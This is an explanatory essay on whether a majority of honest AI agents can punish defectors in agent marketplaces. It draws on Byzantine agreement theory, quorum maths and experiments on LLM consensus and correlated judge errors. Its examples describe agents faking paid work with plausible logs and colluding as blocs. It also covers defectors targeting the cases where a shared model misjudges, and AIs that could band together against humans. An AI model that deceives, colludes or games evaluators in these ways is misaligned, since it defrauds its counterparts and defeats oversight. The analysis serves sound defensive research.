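# Can a Majority of AI Agents Enforce Shared Norms Against Defectors?

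## The argument that an honest majority can keep the rest in line

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built around a large language model, that takes a general instruction, plans how to carry it out and acts on the plan, for example by trading, running code, posting messages or hiring other agents. When many agents with different owners share a market or a network, they depend on rules of conduct, and some of them will break those rules. Several proposals for such settings assume that if most agents follow the rules, the majority can identify the few that don't, outvote them and punish them. Research on distributed computing and the economics of punishment bears on whether this is true, as do experiments on language-model agents since 2025.

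Agents already trade in large numbers. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) gives figures from the analytics firm Chainalysis for x402, a protocol that lets software pay for online services in cryptocurrency. On one blockchain, the total number of such payments made by agents rose from about 1,500 by mid-2025 to more than 138 million by the third quarter of 2026. More than 87% were for under ten cents. A developer funds the agent's wallet, and the agent spends the money without seeking approval for each purchase. PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a cryptocurrency exchange announced a marketplace where agents hire and pay each other. Oversight lags behind this activity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement by AI researchers from many countries on what needs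 study, notes that agents now act together on the web and that "humans know little about their actions". It calls for institutions that sanction unacceptable behaviour, and it finds that tools for identifying agents are more developed than those for detecting and remedying harm.

Suppose 100 agents in a marketplace of this kind sell each other small services, such as database lookups, translations, and security checks of code. The rule is that an agent that takes payment must do the work it sold. Seventy agents follow the rule. The other 30 take the money and send back made-up results that look right, which takes them almost no work. Can the 70 make the 30 stop, or drive them out?

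A norm is a rule of conduct that members of a group are expected to follow and may be penalized for breaking. The penalty, or sanction, could be a fine, a loss of reputation or removal from the market. An honest agent follows both the norm and the procedure for enforcing it, though it may still be mistaken. A defector breaks at least one of these, but need not intend harm. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) trained language models on bad advice and insecure code, then had them act as marketers, chatbots and fishing fleets in simulated markets. These models broke market norms far more often than models trained on good data, even though they were instructed to comply. A majority coalition is the honest agents acting together against the defectors.

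An honest majority has the most power over a cheater when its members punish together. Suppose agent 12 sells agent 40 a worthless security check. If only agent 40 retaliates by no longer buying from agent 12, agent 12 still has 98 other possible customers. If all 70 honest agents stop buying, agent 12 loses 70 of its 99 possible customers over one bad sale. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute on AI agents in democracies calls this third-party punishment and bases its account of social order on it. Following a model by Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast, the essay focuses on how to get ordinary members to punish, and to punish the same things, whereas most theories of norms focus on how to get members to comply. If members do punish the same things, compliance follows, because agents avoid behavior that is reliably punished.

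### Who does the enforcing

An outside authority, such as a court or the company that runs the marketplace, could apply the sanction. The agents could also apply it themselves, by refusing to trade with a defector or by voting it out. Many schemes combine the two. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, for example, the agents report one another and the environment removes the culprit, which earns nothing from then on.

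Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, lean towards the outside authority. They propose a "governance graph", a formal map of who may act, what monitors can observe, which actions are penalised and how the system records and reviews evidence. One of their reasons bears on the majority argument. Agents that pass every test alone may drift into collusion once they interact, so good behaviour in individual agents doesn't guarantee good behaviour in the group.

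The case for leaving some enforcement to the agents rests mostly on scale. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn that in a large system of agents, each outcome has so many contributors that responsibility becomes hard to trace, and central oversight may not be possible. One of their four proposed layers of defence is a set of market rules that includes reputation and auditing; the others are the safety of each agent, monitoring, and regulation. Ye and Steinhardt similarly argue that the common method of having a trusted model monitor each untrusted one is hard to extend to a decentralised network.

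In practice the two overlap, because even a scheme with a strong central authority needs some of the voluntary cooperation that the majority argument relies on. The Knight essay points out that a court order does nothing if the police will not act on it. Similarly, the marketplace's operator can ban agent 12, but the ban has little effect if the honest agents go on buying from agent 12 somewhere else.

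### The argument in nine conditions

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) gives an unusually clear version of the argument, drawn from anthropology. Christopher Boehm argued that human groups escaped rule by the strongest because weaker members banded together against anyone who tried to dominate them. The AI counterpart is a "Leviathan", a group of cooperating AIs that pool their power against defectors. The paper cautions that this works only while no single agent is stronger than the rest combined, and that AIs able to join forces against a defector can also do so against humans.

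Other versions of the argument depend less on the AIs' goodwill. *The case for AI property rights* argues that AIs would have reason to leave human property alone because each would fear being the next target once expropriation became normal. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) expects legal freedoms to give even unaligned AIs less reason to deceive. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from If Anyone Builds It, questions whether the AIs would stay separate long enough to police each other, because they might merge or build one successor that represents all their goals.

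These versions of the argument differ in what motivates the enforcers, but they depend on much the same conditions, which are listed below for the 100 agents.

1. The honest agents can reach one verdict. After agent 40 complains, all 70 must end up with the same answer about agent 12, even if the 30 defectors tell different stories to different listeners.
2. The verdict is right. Seventy agents can agree without a single dissent that a worthless security check was sound.
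3. The honest agents will pay the cost of punishing. Agent 12 may be the cheapest seller in the market, and every honest agent would do better if the other 69 did the boycotting.
4. The sanction falls on defectors. A complaints procedure is open to all 100 agents, so the 30 can use it to accuse honest competitors.
5. The rules leave a minority no profitable way to bend them. An agent might hold back a piece of information, or time its moves, and earn more than its share without an offence that anyone could name.
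6. Defectors gain no decisive edge by coordinating. Thirty agents that vote as a bloc and write each other good reviews are a different problem from thirty loners.
7. The count of agents is true. If the owner of one defector can register 50 copies of it overnight, there are 80 defectors in the morning and the honest agents are the minority.
8. A majority in number is a majority in power. The 70 may all be small sellers that rent their computers from one of the 30.
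9. Honest agents stay honest. Cheating may spread to agents that watch it pay, which is what *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) set out to test on teams of AI agents.

None of these conditions has to hold perfectly. If removing an agent takes 51 votes and the 30 defectors always protect each other, the 70 honest agents can lose 19 votes and still remove agent 12. The defectors can remove an innocent agent only if at least 21 honest agents vote with them by mistake. But failures of different conditions add up. If ten honest agents believe agent 12's excuse and another ten do not vote, only 50 votes remain and agent 12 stays, though neither failure alone would have saved it. A defence of the majority argument can therefore fail even if each condition, taken separately, is nearly true.

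Whether the honest side has a majority also depends on what is counted. It may have 70 of 100 agents but only a minority of owners, since one company might run all 70 honest agents while 30 different people run the defectors. Votes can also be weighted by stake, meaning assets that an agent deposits as security and can forfeit. If each defector deposits $100 and each honest agent $30, the defectors hold $3,000 of the $5,100 total, about 59%, and win any vote by stake. Bitcoin counts computing power because a count of network addresses would favour anyone able to acquire a lot of them. Where copying an agent costs little, a count of agents is easy to inflate. Stake and computing power are harder to fake but give the rich more votes. An honest-majority assumption has no definite meaning unless it specifies what is counted, and a proof that assumes a majority of computing power does not apply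 to a system that counts accounts.

### Why test the argument against distributed computing

Engineers studied a similar problem long before language models. A computer system has to keep working when some of its parts fail, and the worst kind of failure is a part that sends conflicting information to different places. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals camped around a city who must agree on a plan by messenger, though some of them are traitors. The loyal generals follow the algorithm and must all reach the same plan, whatever the traitors do. A Byzantine agent is the worst kind of defector because it can tell different lies to different agents and coordinate with other defectors.

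The Byzantine generals problem is a good test of the majority argument because its thresholds are exact and its guarantees cover any behaviour by defectors. With unsigned messages, agreement is possible if and only if more than two thirds of the generals are loyal. As long as the number of defectors stays under the threshold, the guarantee holds however clever they are, whereas a marketplace that depends on defectors being lazy or bad at cooperating may fail as soon as a cleverer model comes out. The proofs also guard against relying on informal reasoning, which makes the majority argument so appealing. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to distrust informal arguments about these algorithms, including their own, because they know of no area of mathematics or computer science where such arguments mislead more easily. Researchers have begun to run similar tests on language models. For example,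 *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) tests whether agents can settle on a common number while some of the group work against them.

The 1982 paper already shows the limit of the comparison. Its generals have two aims. All loyal generals should adopt the same plan, and a few traitors should not be able to make them adopt a bad one. Lamport and colleagues define the first aim precisely. They observe that defining the second would require saying exactly what a bad plan is, and "we do not attempt to do so". They offer majority voting as a substitute. They reason that a few traitors can swing the vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case neither plan could be called bad.

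That is reasonable for a choice between attack and retreat, but not for a question of guilt. Suppose the 70 honest agents divide 35 to 35 over whether agent 12 made up its security check, and the 30 defectors vote to acquit, so the result is 65 to 35 for acquittal. Agent 12 either did the check or did not, so the even split among honest agents means that half of them are wrong, not that both answers are acceptable. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) describes the same gap between agreement and correctness in a group of AI validators that must approve a change to a computer system. The change gives a software account the power to alter a live service it could previously only inspect. Every validator proves its identity, follows the voting procedure and answers on time. A quorum, the number of matching votes that the procedure requires, approves the change, which then breaches a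 boundary that was supposed to keep parts of the system apart. The paper calls these validators "honest" because they followed the procedure, whether or not their judgement was good. It separates three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the group agreed, whether what it agreed on meets the standard, and whether acting on it is safe.

Punishment is a further step, and the generals never have to choose it, because a loyal general carries out the plan by definition. An honest agent in the marketplace pays more when it boycotts the cheapest seller, and an agreement protocol gives it no reason to do so. The model also assumes that the list of generals is fixed, that each general knows who sent every message it receives, and that loyal generals do not turn traitor partway through. All three assumptions are in doubt when the participants are programs that an owner can copy, rename or retrain.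 Results on Byzantine agreement therefore apply most directly to the first condition, that the honest agents can reach one verdict, even when defectors coordinate to prevent it. They do not show whether the verdict is right or whether anyone will act on it.

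## How many defectors a group can tolerate and still agree

Suppose agent 40's complaint about agent 12 goes to a vote, and removal requires 51 of the 100 votes. Every agent sends its vote to all the others, and each does its own count. Forty honest agents vote for removal because they think the security check was worthless, and 30 vote against it because they think the check was sound. The 30 defectors tell half of the honest agents that they vote for removal and tell the other half that they vote against it. So 35 honest agents count 70 votes for removal and stop buying from agent 12, while the other 35 count only 40 and go on buying. The honest agents reach two different verdicts even though they all counted correctly and outnumber the defectors by more than two to one.

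The trick works whenever between 21 and 50 honest agents favour removal, because only then can the defectors' 30 votes decide whether a count reaches 51. If 55 honest agents favour it, the group removes agent 12 regardless of what the defectors tell anyone.

*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) addresses the same problem, which came up during work on SIFT, an aircraft-control computer that had to survive faults in its own processors. The designers had "naively assumed" that simple majority voting would keep the processors in step. Lamport later wrote in a note on the paper that engineers generally believed three processors could tolerate one faulty one. The paper showed that they can't if the faulty one sends the other two different messages.

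Every working processor must end up with the same list of everyone's values, and the entry for each working processor must be the value it really sent. The entry for a faulty processor can be anything, as long as it is the same on every list. In the marketplace, all 70 honest agents must hold the same record of 100 votes, so that any counting rule gives them the same result.

### Why three agents can't cope with one liar

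In a group of three agents, 40, 41 and 42, one may be a defector. Agent 40 has examined the security check and tells the other two whether it was worthless or sound. Lamport and colleagues describe this situation as a commander and two lieutenants, and they set two requirements. Honest receivers must accept the same report, and if the sender is honest, they must accept the report it sent.

Suppose agent 40 is honest and sends "worthless" to agents 41 and 42. Agent 42 is the defector and tells agent 41 that agent 40 said "sound". This contradicts the message agent 41 received from agent 40. Since agent 40 is honest, agent 41 must accept "worthless".

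Now suppose agent 40 is the defector. It sends "worthless" to agent 41 and "sound" to agent 42, and agent 42 truthfully passes on what it heard. Agent 41 has received the same two messages as before, so it must again accept "worthless". Agent 42 has heard "sound" from agent 40 and a contradicting claim from agent 41, so by the same reasoning it must accept "sound". The two honest agents have therefore accepted opposite reports. Pease and colleagues proved that no procedure works here, even with an unlimited number of rounds.

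The limit for larger groups follows from this small case. Suppose a procedure let 100 agents always agree despite 34 defectors. Three agents could then run it by simulating the hundred in blocks of 33, 33 and 34. A single defector among the three would corrupt at most 34 of the simulated agents, which the procedure can handle, so the three would reach agreement. Since three agents can't always agree when one of them defects, the procedure can't exist. In general, a group of n agents can tolerate f defectors only if n ≥ 3f + 1, which for 100 agents means at most 33. Lamport and colleagues showed that the same limit applies when agreement only has to be approximate, as with generals who must attack within ten minutes of one another.

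Adding a fourth agent lets the group agree despite one defector. The sender reports to the three others, each of them repeats what it heard to the other two, and each takes the majority of its three reports. If the sender is honest, a lying receiver can corrupt only one of the three reports each honest receiver gets, so the majority is still correct. If the sender is the liar, all three receivers are honest, so they end up with the same three reports and reach the same conclusion.

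With more defectors, agents must also relay what others relayed, and the number of messages grows fast. For 100 agents and 33 defectors, the original algorithm can require about 10^65 messages. In *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, Dolev and Strong reduced this to a number a network could carry. They also proved that with f defectors, no scheme can guarantee agreement in fewer than f + 1 rounds of exchange, or 34 in this example.

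### Why the quorum is 67

A marketplace could apply this limit through a quorum rule. Each honest agent votes for only one verdict, and a verdict takes effect when q of the n agents have voted for it. Any two groups of q agents share at least 2q − n members, which is 34 for a quorum of 67 out of 100. At most 33 of the 100 agents are defectors, so the two groups share at least one honest agent. Since that agent votes for only one verdict, "remove" and "keep" can't both collect 67 votes.

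Defectors may refuse to vote, so the honest agents must be able to reach the quorum without them. This means q can be at most n − f, which is again 67. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a design for networks of software agents, uses both conditions, 2q − n > f and q ≤ n − f. Together they imply n ≥ 3f + 1 again.

Suppose 30 defectors in a market of 100 agents vote for both of two opposing verdicts, hoping to pass both. At a quorum of 51, they need 21 honest votes on each side, or 42 of the 70 available. At a quorum of 67, they need 37 on each side, or 74, which is more than the 70 honest agents can supply. But if there were 34 defectors and 66 honest agents, a quorum of 67 would require only 33 honest votes on each side, and an even split would supply them. Raising the quorum to 68 would prevent this, but then the 66 honest agents could never reach a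 verdict by themselves.

Engineers call these two guarantees safety, meaning that the group never makes conflicting or wrong decisions, and liveness, meaning that it eventually makes a decision. A larger quorum strengthens safety but weakens liveness. With a quorum of 80, even 59 defectors couldn't produce two conflicting verdicts, but 21 could block every verdict by staying silent.

In a system that keeps accounts, a delay is usually better than two contradictory balances, but the choice is harder for punishment. If agent 12 can go on selling until the vote is over, a vote that never ends has the same effect as an acquittal. The 30 defectors then only need to stop the honest agents from finishing a vote. The overlap argument does not ensure that the honest agents will finish either. If they split 35 to 35 and nobody changes its vote, neither side reaches 67 even with the help of all 30 defectors.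 Working protocols have further rounds in which agents move towards a common proposal, but that proposal may be the wrong one.

A bare majority of 51 is enough in some cases, such as when faulty agents crash but never lie, because any two groups of 51 share at least two members and those members won't have voted both ways.

A majority can also be enough against liars if votes can remove an agent but never reinstate it. Suppose agents sign their votes, and any honest agent that sees 51 signed votes to remove agent 12 stops dealing with it and forwards the votes. Even if the defectors show the votes to only a few honest agents, those few will forward them, and eventually all 70 honest agents will have them. This would also end the split described at the start of this section, because the 30 removal votes that the defectors sent to half of the market would reach the other half too. The defectors'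 own 30 votes are still too few to remove an innocent agent.

A bare majority can maintain a blacklist, but it can't safely maintain a ledger while some of the voters lie, because the order of events matters in a ledger. Suppose agent 12 withdraws its deposit when half of the market has seen the 51 votes and the other half hasn't. Some agents will treat the withdrawal as valid and others as theft. Appeals and readmissions cause the same problem because they create a second verdict that can conflict with the first.

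### How the threshold moves

The figure of 33 depends on how messages travel and what defectors can do to them. The table shows the largest number of faulty agents that a group of 100 can tolerate and still be sure of agreeing, if every agent can reach every other.

| Messages | Delays | Kind of fault | Faulty agents tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned | Known maximum | Any behaviour | 33 |
| Signed | Known maximum | Any behaviour | Any number |
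| Signed, and agents that were offline must accept the result | Known maximum | Any behaviour | 49 |
| Signed or unsigned | Uncertain | Any behaviour | 33 |
| Signed or unsigned | Uncertain | Crashes only | 49 |
| Signed or unsigned | No maximum | Crashes only | 0, for procedures without random choices |

Signatures help by exposing the lie that stops three agents from agreeing. If agent 40 signs "worthless" for one receiver and "sound" for the other, the two can compare messages and see that agent 40 lied. Agent 40 can still try to prevent agreement by sending nothing until the last round and then sending a signed report to a single honest agent, which accepts the report but has no time to pass it on.

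In 1983, Dolev and Strong published a procedure that lets honest agents agree despite defectors, which Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a blog on distributed computing, explains. Each agent adds its signature to a report before forwarding it, and a report that arrives in round k counts only if k different agents have signed it. To withstand 30 defectors, the procedure runs for 31 rounds. A report that arrives in the last round must carry 31 signatures, so at least one is from an honest agent, and that agent has already sent the report to everyone.

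With any number of defectors, the procedure ensures only that honest agents agree on what each agent said, including the defectors. An honest majority is still necessary for the vote to come out right. If 60 of the 100 agents were defectors, the 40 honest agents would all hold the same list of votes but would lose 60 to 40.

An honest majority is also necessary if any agent has been offline. Whether a report counts depends on the round in which it arrived, and Decentralized Thoughts points out that an agent can't later prove to an outsider when it received something. A buyer that comes back online and wants to know whether agent 12 is still in good standing can only ask the others. If half or more of them are defectors, the buyer has no safe way to choose between their answers.

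These results all assume a known maximum delay, so silence after the deadline proves a fault. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) considers cases where a maximum exists but nobody knows it, or where it holds only after some unknown time. In both cases the limit returns to n ≥ 3f + 1, even with signatures.

The proof is easy to follow with 34 defectors and two groups of 33 honest agents. The first group thinks the check was worthless, the second thinks it was sound, and messages between the two groups are slow. The defectors tell each group that they agree with it. The first group therefore hears 67 agents say "worthless" and nothing from the other 33. It can't wait for them indefinitely, because a procedure that tolerates 34 faults has to finish even if those 33 have crashed. So it decides "worthless", and the second group, by the same logic,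 decides "sound". The defectors didn't have to forge any messages, because the genuine ones that would expose them arrive only after both groups have decided.

Dwork and colleagues instead separated the two guarantees. Below the threshold, their protocols never produce conflicting decisions, however late messages arrive, and they reach a decision once message delays stabilise. DISC (2007), a conference on distributed computing, cited this insight when it awarded the paper a prize.

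An open market of language-model agents belongs in the rows with uncertain delays, because one agent may answer in a second while another spends several minutes running tests or waiting behind other users' requests. The operator could pick a deadline, but Dwork and colleagues warn that if it is too short, all the processors could soon count as faulty. A longer, safer deadline gives agent 12 more time to sell. So 33 defectors out of 100 is the sensible planning figure, and the example's 30 are already close to it.

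The thresholds also assume that every agent can talk directly to every other. In most markets, each agent deals with only a few partners, and defectors may sit on the routes between honest agents. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) gives the condition for such networks, which comes from older work. Besides n ≥ 3f + 1, the number of defectors must be less than half the network's connectivity, which is the smallest number of agents whose removal would disconnect the network. To withstand 30 defectors, the marketplace would need a connectivity of at least 61, so every agent would need at least 61 partners. If one honest agent has only ten partners, the guarantee fails at five defectors, even though the other 95 agents are honest. Lamport and colleagues showed that if agents sign their messages and delays are known, the honest agents only need to form a connected network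 among themselves.

### What language models do when they have to agree

The theorems apply to agents that follow a correct procedure exactly, which a language model told to "reach agreement" may not do. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer gave groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents random starting numbers between 0 and 50 and asked them to settle on one. In each round, every agent proposed a number with a short justification, saw all the other proposals, and voted on whether to stop. A run ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It succeeded if all the honest agents then held the same number and one of them had started with it.

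With no defectors, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of 16 in 33.3%. When the instructions mentioned that malicious agents might be present, even though none were, the larger model's success rate fell from 75.4% to 59.1%.

These results are very poor for such an easy task. All the agents saw the same list of proposals, so the rule "everyone adopts the lowest number on the list" would have succeeded every time, after one round. The experiment measured how well the models improvise a procedure.

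The researchers then added between one and four malicious agents to eight honest ones. Success fell further, mainly because runs reached the time limit without agreement. The groups seldom settled on an invalid result. These attackers were much weaker than Byzantine agents, since they had to send everyone the same message and couldn't impersonate others or suppress messages. They therefore couldn't tell the lie used in the three-agent proof, but they still prevented agreement. In the marketplace, agent 12 benefits from this kind of failure.

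Anand and Pappas ran a similar game with 15 honest agents, all using a Llama model with three billion parameters, and a growing number of malicious ones. According to the theory, 15 honest agents can withstand seven defectors. The prompted agents often failed to agree even when there were far fewer. In one set of experiments, they agreed in seven of ten trials with no defectors, one of ten with two, and three of ten with four.

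The remedy was a filter from the 1980s that takes only a few lines of code. It removed the f lowest and f highest proposals before an honest agent saw them, where f was the number of defectors to guard against. With the filter, the agents agreed in about 100% of trials. Whether f was exact made little difference. When Anand and Pappas set it to six while the true number was zero, two or four, every trial succeeded. Without the filter, the agents agreed in only 60% of trials even when there were no defectors.

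The filter kept working even beyond the theoretical limit, which shows how mild the attack was. The malicious agents did not know about the filter, and they had instructions to push towards the ends of the range, where the filter removes values. Anand and Pappas note that an attacker could evade it by proposing numbers inside the honest range.

Both experiments used small open models, and the gap between the two Qwen models suggests that size matters a good deal, so the success rates are a poor guide to how stronger models would perform. The case for counting votes with ordinary code depends less on which models were tested. A model may be the right tool for judging whether a security check was worthless, but there is no reason to have it count the votes too.

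Trimming the extremes works for numbers, which a program can sort. Written answers need some other ranking, and defectors can manipulate one that relies on what agents report about themselves. One method, CP-WBFT, gives more weight to agents that report high confidence. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes it as reportedly reliable even when many agents are faulty. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested it in groups of four strong models, two weaker ones and a liar that always reported full confidence. With all seven agents connected, the strong agents' accuracy on 30 common-sense questions fell from 85% to 17%. These were GPT-5 agents, so the problem is not confined to small models.

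Lee and colleagues had each agent score the others' answers, discard up to three that scored below its own, and then revise. The strong agents' accuracy fell only from 83% to 82%. On 100 mathematics problems, with a different pair of models, it fell from 81% to 78%, compared with a fall from 81% to 50% under the confidence method. The improvement depends on agents being able to recognise a bad answer, which is reasonable to expect in school mathematics, but a plausible fake security check is harder to recognise.

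Another design needs only an honest majority. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025), a panel of evaluators scores every answer on five criteria, and a program combines the scores by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A minority of evaluators that give full marks to their allies and zero to everyone else can't move this point far. The design assumes signed messages and a known maximum delay, the conditions under which the table also allows more than 33 defectors. It also has no leader. In many voting protocols, one agent at a time makes a proposal for the rest to approve, and a defector in that position can waste the whole round. With 30 defectors out of 100 and leaders chosen at random, that would happen in about three rounds out of ten.

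### Does punishment need everyone to agree?

One could reply that this standard is too strict, because punishing Agent 12 doesn't require 70 identical verdicts. If 40 customers leave, its business may fail, whatever the rest believe.

*IBGP* (Mao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this idea as the "imperfect Byzantine generals problem". Some tasks need only k agents to act together, such as a hunt in which a few predators can bring down an animal. Either at least k honest agents must act, or none should, because a smaller group would waste their effort. If every honest agent sees the need to act, at least k must do so.

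In their protocol, agents that are willing to act say so in each of several rounds. An agent stays in only if it hears at least k + t others say yes, where t is the number of possible attackers, because then at least k of them are honest. After the last round, it acts if it still hears k say yes. The attackers' best chance is to support the plan and then stop saying yes to some of the agents in the last round. To prevent this, a shared random device picks the number of rounds, which stays secret until the end. If every number from 1 to 20 is equally likely, the attackers will guess the last round correctly at most 5% of the time.

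Mao and colleagues tested the protocol in simulated games with one or two attackers. It scored 96% to 100% for robustness in seven of eight settings and 51.5% in the eighth, a small StarCraft battle. In a game where five of ten agents had to arrive at the same time despite two attackers, it scored 100%, while two rival defences scored 13% and 7%.

The marketplace gains too, but how much depends on the size of the boycott. If it takes 40 agents to hurt agent 12, an honest agent must hear 70 say yes before it can be sure of 40 honest partners. If the defectors stay silent, every honest agent in the market has to say yes. A boycott of 20 requires only 50 yeses, and it would remain possible even with 40 defectors and 60 honest agents, which is past the limit of one third. The protocol does need a random device that no defector can read or influence, and somebody has to run that device.

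Agents may not need a protocol to boycott agent 12, because each customer that leaves costs it some revenue whether or not others follow. Coordination matters mainly when a small boycott would hurt its participants more than it hurts agent 12.

But partial agreement allows two conflicting punishments at once. Suppose 35 honest agents believe agent 40's complaint, and the other 35 believe that agent 40 invented it to harm a competitor. The first group calls for a boycott of agent 12 and the second for a boycott of agent 40. The 30 defectors support both, so each boycott has 65 supporters, more than the 50 it needs, and both go ahead. This satisfies every condition of the imperfect problem, even though half of the honest agents are punishing the victim. The market may survive that if the only penalty is lost business, since buyers can change their minds next week. But a confiscated deposit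 can go to only one of the two agents, so confiscation again requires 67 votes.

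## When honest agents share the same mistakes

A quorum of 67 keeps the market from reaching two conflicting verdicts, but the one it reaches can still be wrong. Suppose agent 12 submits its security check with a fake log seeming to show a full scan of the code. All 70 honest agents run on the same language model, which tends to accept a detailed log as proof that the work was done. They vote on time and clear agent 12 with 70 votes, or 100 if the defectors join them. No Byzantine protocol would detect a fault, because no honest agent lied or sent two different votes.

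Byzantine guarantees assume that every agent outside the faulty minority works correctly. This is reasonable for an aircraft computer, where every working processor gets the same sum from the same numbers, but not for agents that must judge whether someone's work was genuine. The Honest Quorum Problem that He and Yu describe arises when enough honest agents make the same error to decide a vote. The reason is often a common-mode failure, in which one cause, such as shared model weights, makes many agents fail in the same way at once.

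### What a count of votes can't prove

He and Yu prove that no voting rule can solve this problem by itself. Suppose a rule depends only on who voted and how, and it accepts 67 signed votes to clear agent 12. The voters may have correctly seen that agent 12 did the work, or agent 12 may have faked the work and fooled them. The signatures and totals are the same either way, so the rule clears agent 12 even if it faked the work. Requiring 90 votes or even unanimity doesn't help, because the argument applies to any set of votes that the rule accepts.

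The proof shows that a guarantee has to rest on something besides the count. It doesn't show that real majorities are often wrong, because it lets honest agents make any mistakes, however improbable. He and Yu list four candidates for what a guarantee could rest on: a program that can check the answer, a verifier that everyone trusts, independent evidence, or a known limit on how many honest agents will make the same mistake. In the marketplace, a buyer could plant a flaw in some code and see whether agent 12 finds it.

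Another of their theorems concerns copies of the same model. If some event makes every copy endorse the same wrong verdict, and there are enough copies to reach the quorum, the verdict is wrong whenever the event happens. The chance of a wrong verdict is therefore at least the chance of the event, and adding copies doesn't lower this minimum. The result is easy to overlook because adding voters reduces most other kinds of error.

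### Seventy agents that are right 90% of the time

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic reason for trusting a majority, now known as the jury theorem. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and voters err independently, the majority's chance of being right increases with the size of the group and approaches certainty.

Suppose each of the 70 honest agents misjudges a case 10% of the time, and agent 12 is falsely accused. If all 30 defectors vote for removal, mistaken votes from 21 honest agents are enough to reach 51. On average, seven honest agents will be wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that 21 or more are wrong is about three in a million, and the chance that more than half are wrong is about three in a billion billion.

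Suppose that in 2% of cases something misleads all 70 honest agents at once, such as a log format that their shared model misreads. In the other cases each agent errs independently about 8.2% of the time, which keeps its overall error rate at 10%. The chance of removing an innocent agent is then 2%, nearly 7,000 times higher than before. It would still be 2% with 700 honest agents and 300 defectors.

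Testing the agents one at a time wouldn't reveal the difference, since each is still right 90% of the time. Comparing them in pairs would reveal only part of it. In this example, the correlation between any two agents' errors is only about 0.18, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together. As He and Yu point out, two groups can have the same error rates and pairwise correlations and still differ greatly in how often a large part of the group is wrong at once.

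Engineers ran into the same problem with ordinary software. They had hoped to make critical programs more reliable by having separate teams write several versions and taking a majority vote of their outputs. In a test that John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported in 1986, programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of one program. Each version was very reliable over a million tests, but two or more versions failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

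### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had picked the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the rate was 60%, against 33% for random choices among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another, it was 42%, against 13%. The rate was higher between models with the same developer or the same basic design. It was also higher between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published link between them.

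*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) studied 130 models and found the same trend towards similar mistakes as models improve. It also found that models acting as judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). If a defector runs on the same model as most of its jurors, they may therefore judge it leniently without intending to.

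*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of how shared mistakes affect voting. Nine models from seven developers judged how one sentence relates to another on 1,000 items, each labeled by 100 people. The models' majority verdict matched the human majority 72% of the time, while nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Even when the nine were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

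Kohli uses a formula from survey statistics to express this as a number of votes. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent judges. Nine judges with the measured correlation of 0.39 are worth 2.2 independent judges. Seventy would be worth 2.5, and adding more could never raise the total above 2.6.

Some of the items are ambiguous, so part of the shared error may be a shared disagreement with the human labellers. Ambiguity can't explain all of it, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on a different task with fixed right answers. Kohli estimates that ten human labellers are worth between 4.0 and 5.8.

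*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. On many questions, the majority outvoted a model that had answered correctly.

Models can converge in this way without influencing one another. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) tested groups of models on a well-known logic puzzle and a disguised version of it. On the original, models in reasoning mode agreed almost as much when they couldn't see the other members' answers. On the disguised version, the models agreed almost completely and were mostly wrong.

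Better models make fewer mistakes, so a jury of them may well be wrong less often. But if all the models share a larger fraction of the mistakes that remain, a vote will catch a smaller fraction of them.

### One manipulation can turn many votes

The 2% in the example arose by chance. Agent 12 could escape almost every time by learning which cases mislead the jury and cheating only in those. The jury's error rate on ordinary cases would stay the same. The researchers He and Yu warn that an average measured on routine work no longer applies once an adversary chooses the cases.

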